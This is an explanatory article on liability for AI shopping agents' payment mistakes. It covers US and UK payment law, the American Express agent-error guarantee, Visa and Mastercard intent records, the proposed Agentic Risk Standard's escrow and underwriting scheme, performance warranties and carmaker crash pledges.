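Under OpenAI's terms, users must raise their agents' payment errors with their bank or payment provider, but an American bank may have no duty to refund the money. American Express has promised to cover purchases that an AI agent gets wrong, but its published terms still describe that cover as a future benefit.

### When an agent's purchase counts as authorised

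Regulation E protects customers against unauthorised debit payments, but generally not if they gave someone else the means to pay. A customer who gives card details to an AI agent may therefore have to pay for purchases they never intended, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. The association published it after a two-day meeting with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups.

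The association calls the law's application to AI agents uncertain, but *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, treats disputes between customers and their banks as largely settled in the banks' favour. Under Regulation E, a customer who hands over credentials is presumed to have authorised the payments that follow, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. The customer generally stays responsible until the bank learns that the agent no longer has permission.

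Customers have more grounds to contest a credit card payment. A card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But cardholders can still dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss.

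Suppose a customer asks an agent for green shoes under $200, and the agent buys a non-refundable red pair for $180. The shop sends what the agent ordered.

| How the customer paid | Who probably bears the $180 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debit card | The customer | The bank can treat the payment as authorised |
| Credit card | The customer, or the shop if a dispute succeeds | The customer never wanted red shoes, but the shop delivered what the agent ordered |
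| American Express card, once its promise takes effect | American Express | The purchase differs from the customer's recorded request |
| Digital currency outside the card networks | The customer, unless the payment system offers its own refund | The card networks' protections don't apply |

The shop never saw the word "green", so it could not have caught the mistake. Making the shop pay gives no incentive to those who could have. Goodwin notes that large merchants can pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

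It isn't always clear whether the agent made a mistake. In one of Goodwin's examples, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, while the provider could argue that nobody asked for a longer layover.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes an AI agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The flights are non-refundable and on the wrong weekend, the hotel is 40 minutes from the beach, and the agent has accepted an offer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. The family could prove that the weekend was wrong if it had stated the dates. Whether the hotel was a mistake depends on what the family said about the beach.

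Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wants the industry to settle in advance who pays for such failures, for example by asking which party could prevent them most cheaply. The Consumer Bankers Association also prefers rules agreed within the industry, and thinks new law is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. Its members have an interest in that outcome, since banks would pay if Regulation E covered agents' mistakes. Wagman thinks private rules work well for identity checks and payment flows but badly for liability, because each firm wants the others to bear the loss.

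Congress has shown some interest but has done little so far. In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster asked what would happen when an agent did something unauthorised with a payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, another bank trade group, replied that people were only beginning to investigate such questions (Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

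British law has a similar gap. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that a customer who approves a payment with a PIN or fingerprint is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods. Britain's refund rules for scam victims may not help either, because they are designed for cases where a scammer deceives a person. If a fraudster tricks the AI system, the customer may have made no decision at the moment of payment, and it is unclear how the gross negligence test would apply.

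### What American Express has promised

On 14 April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which is to cover charges caused by "AI agent error". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main conditions. The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express itself. The agent must be registered with the company and connected to its software for AI shopping. The agent must also send the company the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer asked for and confirmed.

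Any purchase that deviates from that record counts as an error. If the shop allows returns, the customer must first start one. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the mistake. Its summary of the terms sets no maximum payment or excess, but the company has not yet published the full terms and can change them at any time.

American Express may reject a claim if it is fraudulent or if the request was too subjective to verify, such as one for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. A claim over the red shoes would qualify for the guarantee because their colour can be verified. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, used the same colours when he explained the guarantee to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

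Other requests are harder to classify. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* illustrates the promise with a customer who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. Anyone can check the price, but "quiet" looks like the kind of word the exclusion targets. A customer who asked for a room facing away from the street would have a stronger claim.

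The exclusion might still improve the product, because an agent that turns vague wishes into specific conditions before it buys will make fewer mistakes. In October American Express presented a system that checks a customer's intent before the agent completes a purchase, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). Checking at that stage could prevent mistakes as well as help settle claims.

The protection doesn't appear to be in force yet. American Express wrote in April that it would apply "in the future". Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer guide from November, said American Express was "currently" the only card provider with such protection. That claim goes further than the company's own wording.

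American Express has since connected its first outside agent. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents pay for things, opened to some US subscribers on 13 November and to more in early December. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that purchases carry the card's ordinary benefits and protections, but does not mention the new promise. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also refers to existing card protections.

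ChatGPT Wallet users have to approve each purchase, which could weaken the promise even after it takes effect. If a customer overlooks the colour and approves a basket with red shoes in it, American Express might treat the approval as a new request that replaced the original. The published summary doesn't make clear whether it would. Wagman considers an agent that needs approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and so expects the approval step to disappear in time.

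### American Express pays, but the developer can fix the agent

When OpenAI's agent buys the wrong shoes, OpenAI is the company that can retrain the model or add a final check of the order. The published summary of the American Express promise includes no right for American Express to recover refunds from the agent's developer, though a separate contract between the two companies might.

Suppose a registered agent makes a million purchases a year, and one in 1,000 is a $180 mistake that the customer can't return. American Express would pay $180,000 a year. If the developer could halve the errors by spending $50,000 on better checks, American Express would save $90,000 and the developer would save nothing in refunds. The developer might still buy the checks to keep its users happy, but the guarantee gives it no reason to.

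American Express could supply one. It decides which agents to register, and it could require the checks or charge developers whose agents make many mistakes. It would also have unusually good information, because it would see the customer's request, the charge and sometimes the contents of the basket for many agents. It is therefore well placed to do the kind of bargaining Calabresi and Melamed had in mind.

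How hard American Express can bargain depends on the agent. It could drop a small shopping start-up without losing much business, but dropping ChatGPT, which 1.2 billion people use each week, could cost it far more than the refunds.

The company seems to regard the refunds mainly as a cost of attracting business. When Kubinec (2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*) asked what the protection would cost, Gebb replied that agents would improve over time and that confident customers would bring more transactions to the network. That is a sensible commercial reason to offer a guarantee, but it relies on somebody else improving the agents.

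### Visa and Mastercard ask for records

Visa and Mastercard have focused on proving what the customer asked for. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa published its framework on 18 April 2026. Firms whose agents pay through Visa must register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them, and keep records. TinyFish's *when the first agent purchase gets disputed* adds that order confirmations must be kept for 120 days and that cardholders must acknowledge their responsibility.

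On 5 March, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a system that combines a customer's identity, instructions and resulting purchase in one record that is hard to alter (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*). Mastercard's *verifiable intent* describes this record as a clear audit trail for disputes, which is different from a promise to pay.

| Network | What it asks of the agent's provider, or offers it | What a customer can expect after an agent's mistake |
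| --- | --- | --- |
| American Express | Register the agent and send the customer's confirmed request | A refund if the mistake is verifiable, once the promise takes effect |
| Visa | Register, authenticate instructions, enforce limits and keep records | Ordinary dispute rights |
| Mastercard | A shared record of identity, instructions and purchase | Ordinary dispute rights, with better evidence |

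Those dispute rights fit agents poorly. TinyFish found no category for agent mistakes in either network's public dispute guides, so the buyer of the red shoes would have to file under a category meant for something else. Worldpay, a payment processor, likewise says in *agentic commerce liability is still being written* that how the merchant, bank and agent provider should divide losses is largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

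Better records would make a guarantee easier to run. A bank may currently see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). But a record can make the customer's position worse if it proves only that the agent had permission to spend. Google has a system that tracks an agent's spending, and the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls it "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

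Some card issuers have blocked certain agents. JPMorgan Chase stops agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given the agents their card numbers, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. American Express told customers in late November that agents that sign in with a customer's credentials might no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

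Blocking an agent prevents its mistakes without anyone having to improve it, but may also send the purchases elsewhere. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will choose new payment systems, such as those based on digital currencies, that lack the card networks' protections.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which would limit a user's possible losses in advance, before an AI agent handles any money. The researchers work at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies in the field. Their scheme uses three old commercial tools. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Collateral is money that the agent's provider deposits and may forfeit. In underwriting, an insurer-like firm charges a premium and agrees to cover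 the loss.

Their running example is a user who wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. The user and the provider sign an agreement that defines success, and the user puts the $2 service fee into escrow.
2. The underwriter reviews the job. It asks the user for a premium of 20 cents and the provider for collateral of $1.
3. The agent receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
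4. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange was correct, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back.
5. If it was wrong, the user gets the fee back and can claim the lost money from the underwriter, up to the agreed limit. The provider may lose its $1.

If the limit covers the whole $10, the user can lose only the premium. A user who declines the cover, or whose provider refuses to deposit collateral, must accept the full risk in writing before going ahead.

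For jobs that don't involve the user's money, such as preparing slides, the scheme holds only the fee in escrow and refunds it if the work fails. Hua and colleagues put tax returns in this group and treat the fee as the most the user can lose, yet they point out that a wrong return can lead to penalties and audits. If an agent charged $20 and made a $1,000 mistake, refunding the fee would cover 2% of the loss. Any vendor that only refunds failed tasks leaves the same gap. The scheme would also have trouble with a deletion like the one at PocketOS, because someone would have to value the data beforehand.

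#### How the scheme sets its prices

In the version that Hua and colleagues tested, the collateral *D* and the premium Π depend on the amount at risk, *M*, and the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *p*:

D = σ(p) · M, where σ(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

Π = p · (1 − σ(p)) · M · (1 + λ)

The function σ rises from near 0 towards 1 as the job gets riskier. *m* is the risk at which the provider must deposit half the amount, and *s* controls how sharply the required deposit rises around that point. The *loading* λ is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. The table below shows the results for a $100 job with *m* at 20%, *s* at 10 and no loading. The last column uses the paper's assumption that providers become less willing to take part as the collateral grows.

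| Estimated chance of failure | Provider's collateral | User's premium | Chance that the provider deposits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $18 | $4.09 | 75% |
| 15% | $38 | $9.34 | 60% |
| 35% | $82 | $6.38 | 25% |

The premium is lower for the riskiest job because the collateral would pay for most of the loss. Collateral is also the part of the scheme most likely to make agents safer. A provider that would forfeit $38 of every $100 lost gains from any safeguard that costs less than 38% of the losses it prevents. Under the American Express promise, as published, the developer could bear none of the loss.

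#### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. They made up the rates to test how the scheme behaves rather than taking them from real agents. When the underwriter judged risks perfectly and added no loading to premiums, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ran out of money. A loading of 100% doubled premiums, so far fewer users bought cover and losses fell by only 24%. A loading of 10% was enough to keep the underwriter solvent.

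These figures overstate the scheme's benefit to users because they leave out the premiums users paid. Someone who pays $9 to avoid an expected loss of $15 is $6 better off, but the simulation would count the whole $15 as saved.

The results depended heavily on how well the underwriter judged risk. When it failed to recognise risky jobs, it charged too little, so more users bought cover and their losses fell by as much as 91%. But the underwriter lost far more money than it had, and in practice it would stop paying claims. Hua and colleagues accept that pricing the risk is the hard part, and nobody yet has good data on how often agents fail at different tasks.

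The number of failures also fell, by 12% to 23% depending on the loading. But each simulated agent had a fixed chance of failing, so none could improve. Failures fell because providers sometimes refused to deposit collateral, and half of those jobs didn't go ahead. A cancelled job with a 35% chance of failing would have succeeded 65% of the time, so users also lost useful work. Finding out whether providers with money at stake build better agents would require a real trial.

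Hua contrasts the scheme with research that tries to make failures rarer, saying, "Probability is not a guarantee" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). The distinction is fair, but the scheme's main limitation is that it can compensate every user without making any agent more reliable.

### Warranties on an AI system's performance

Businesses can also buy warranties that cover how well an AI system performs overall. Armilla, a start-up that tests and insures AI systems, arranges such warranties after evaluating a vendor's product. The insurers Swiss Re, Chaucer and Greenlight Re back them. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has backed similar guarantees for years.

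Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives two examples of what a vendor might guarantee. One is that a model for assessing insurance applications predicts with 92% accuracy on a defined dataset. The other is that a customer-service chatbot cuts the number of conversations passed to staff by 20%.

A performance warranty leaves many individual mistakes uncovered. If the first model assessed 10,000 applications at exactly 92% accuracy, it would get 800 wrong and still meet the warranty. At 90% it would get 1,000 wrong, and the warranty would cover the shortfall. In either case, an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected would get nothing from the warranty.

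The choice of data also matters, because a model can reach 92% on the agreed test but do worse on next year's applications. A vendor could also meet the chatbot's target by making it harder for customers to reach a person, which would make the service worse.

These warranties could improve safety mainly through the evaluation that precedes them. Insurers lose money if the evaluation misses a weakness, so they have a reason to want a strict one, and a vendor that fails can fix its product and try again. Once the warranty is in place, the insurer pays for failures, so the vendor has less to lose from them, though they could still damage its reputation and raise its next premium.

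Armilla's description gives no limits, exclusions or record of claims, so it can't show whether the warranties have made any product more accurate. Armilla, which sells these guarantees, repeats a forecast from the research firm IDC that 90% of AI vendors will rely on insured performance guarantees by 2028, but doesn't say in its article how many have them now.

There is probably demand for these guarantees, though. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions.

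### Carmakers that pay for automated driving

A carmaker can both control the driving software and pay for a crash, two roles that the card promise separates. In July 2025 the Chinese manufacturer BYD said it would cover losses from accidents that its automated parking system caused in China. Owners could claim from BYD instead of their own insurer, so the accident would not raise their premiums.

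Mercedes-Benz made a broader promise about a riskier activity, saying it would accept responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused while in control of the car. Drive Pilot works only under set conditions, such as slow traffic on approved motorways, and the driver has to take over when prompted. A driver who ignored the prompt could still be liable.

If a BYD car scrapes a pillar while parking itself, BYD can examine the software, correct the fault and send the correction to its other cars. Every scrape this prevents saves BYD a repair bill. The owner can do little but watch and brake while the car parks, so covering the whole loss shouldn't cause much carelessness. These conditions are nearly ideal for a loss guarantee, and parking accidents are cheap enough that BYD could pay for thousands of them.

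Few AI products meet all of those conditions. Unlike a scraped door, a bad hotel booking may be hard to verify and to price. A carmaker can change its own parking software, but many deployers license their models from another company.

The promises alone don't show that BYD or Mercedes-Benz built safer systems because of them. Each company may have waited until its system was reliable enough to make the promise cheap, in which case the guarantee is a sign of safety but not a cause of it. Comparing accidents per parking attempt before and after BYD's pledge would give better evidence, although owners who know that BYD will pay may let the car try tighter spaces.
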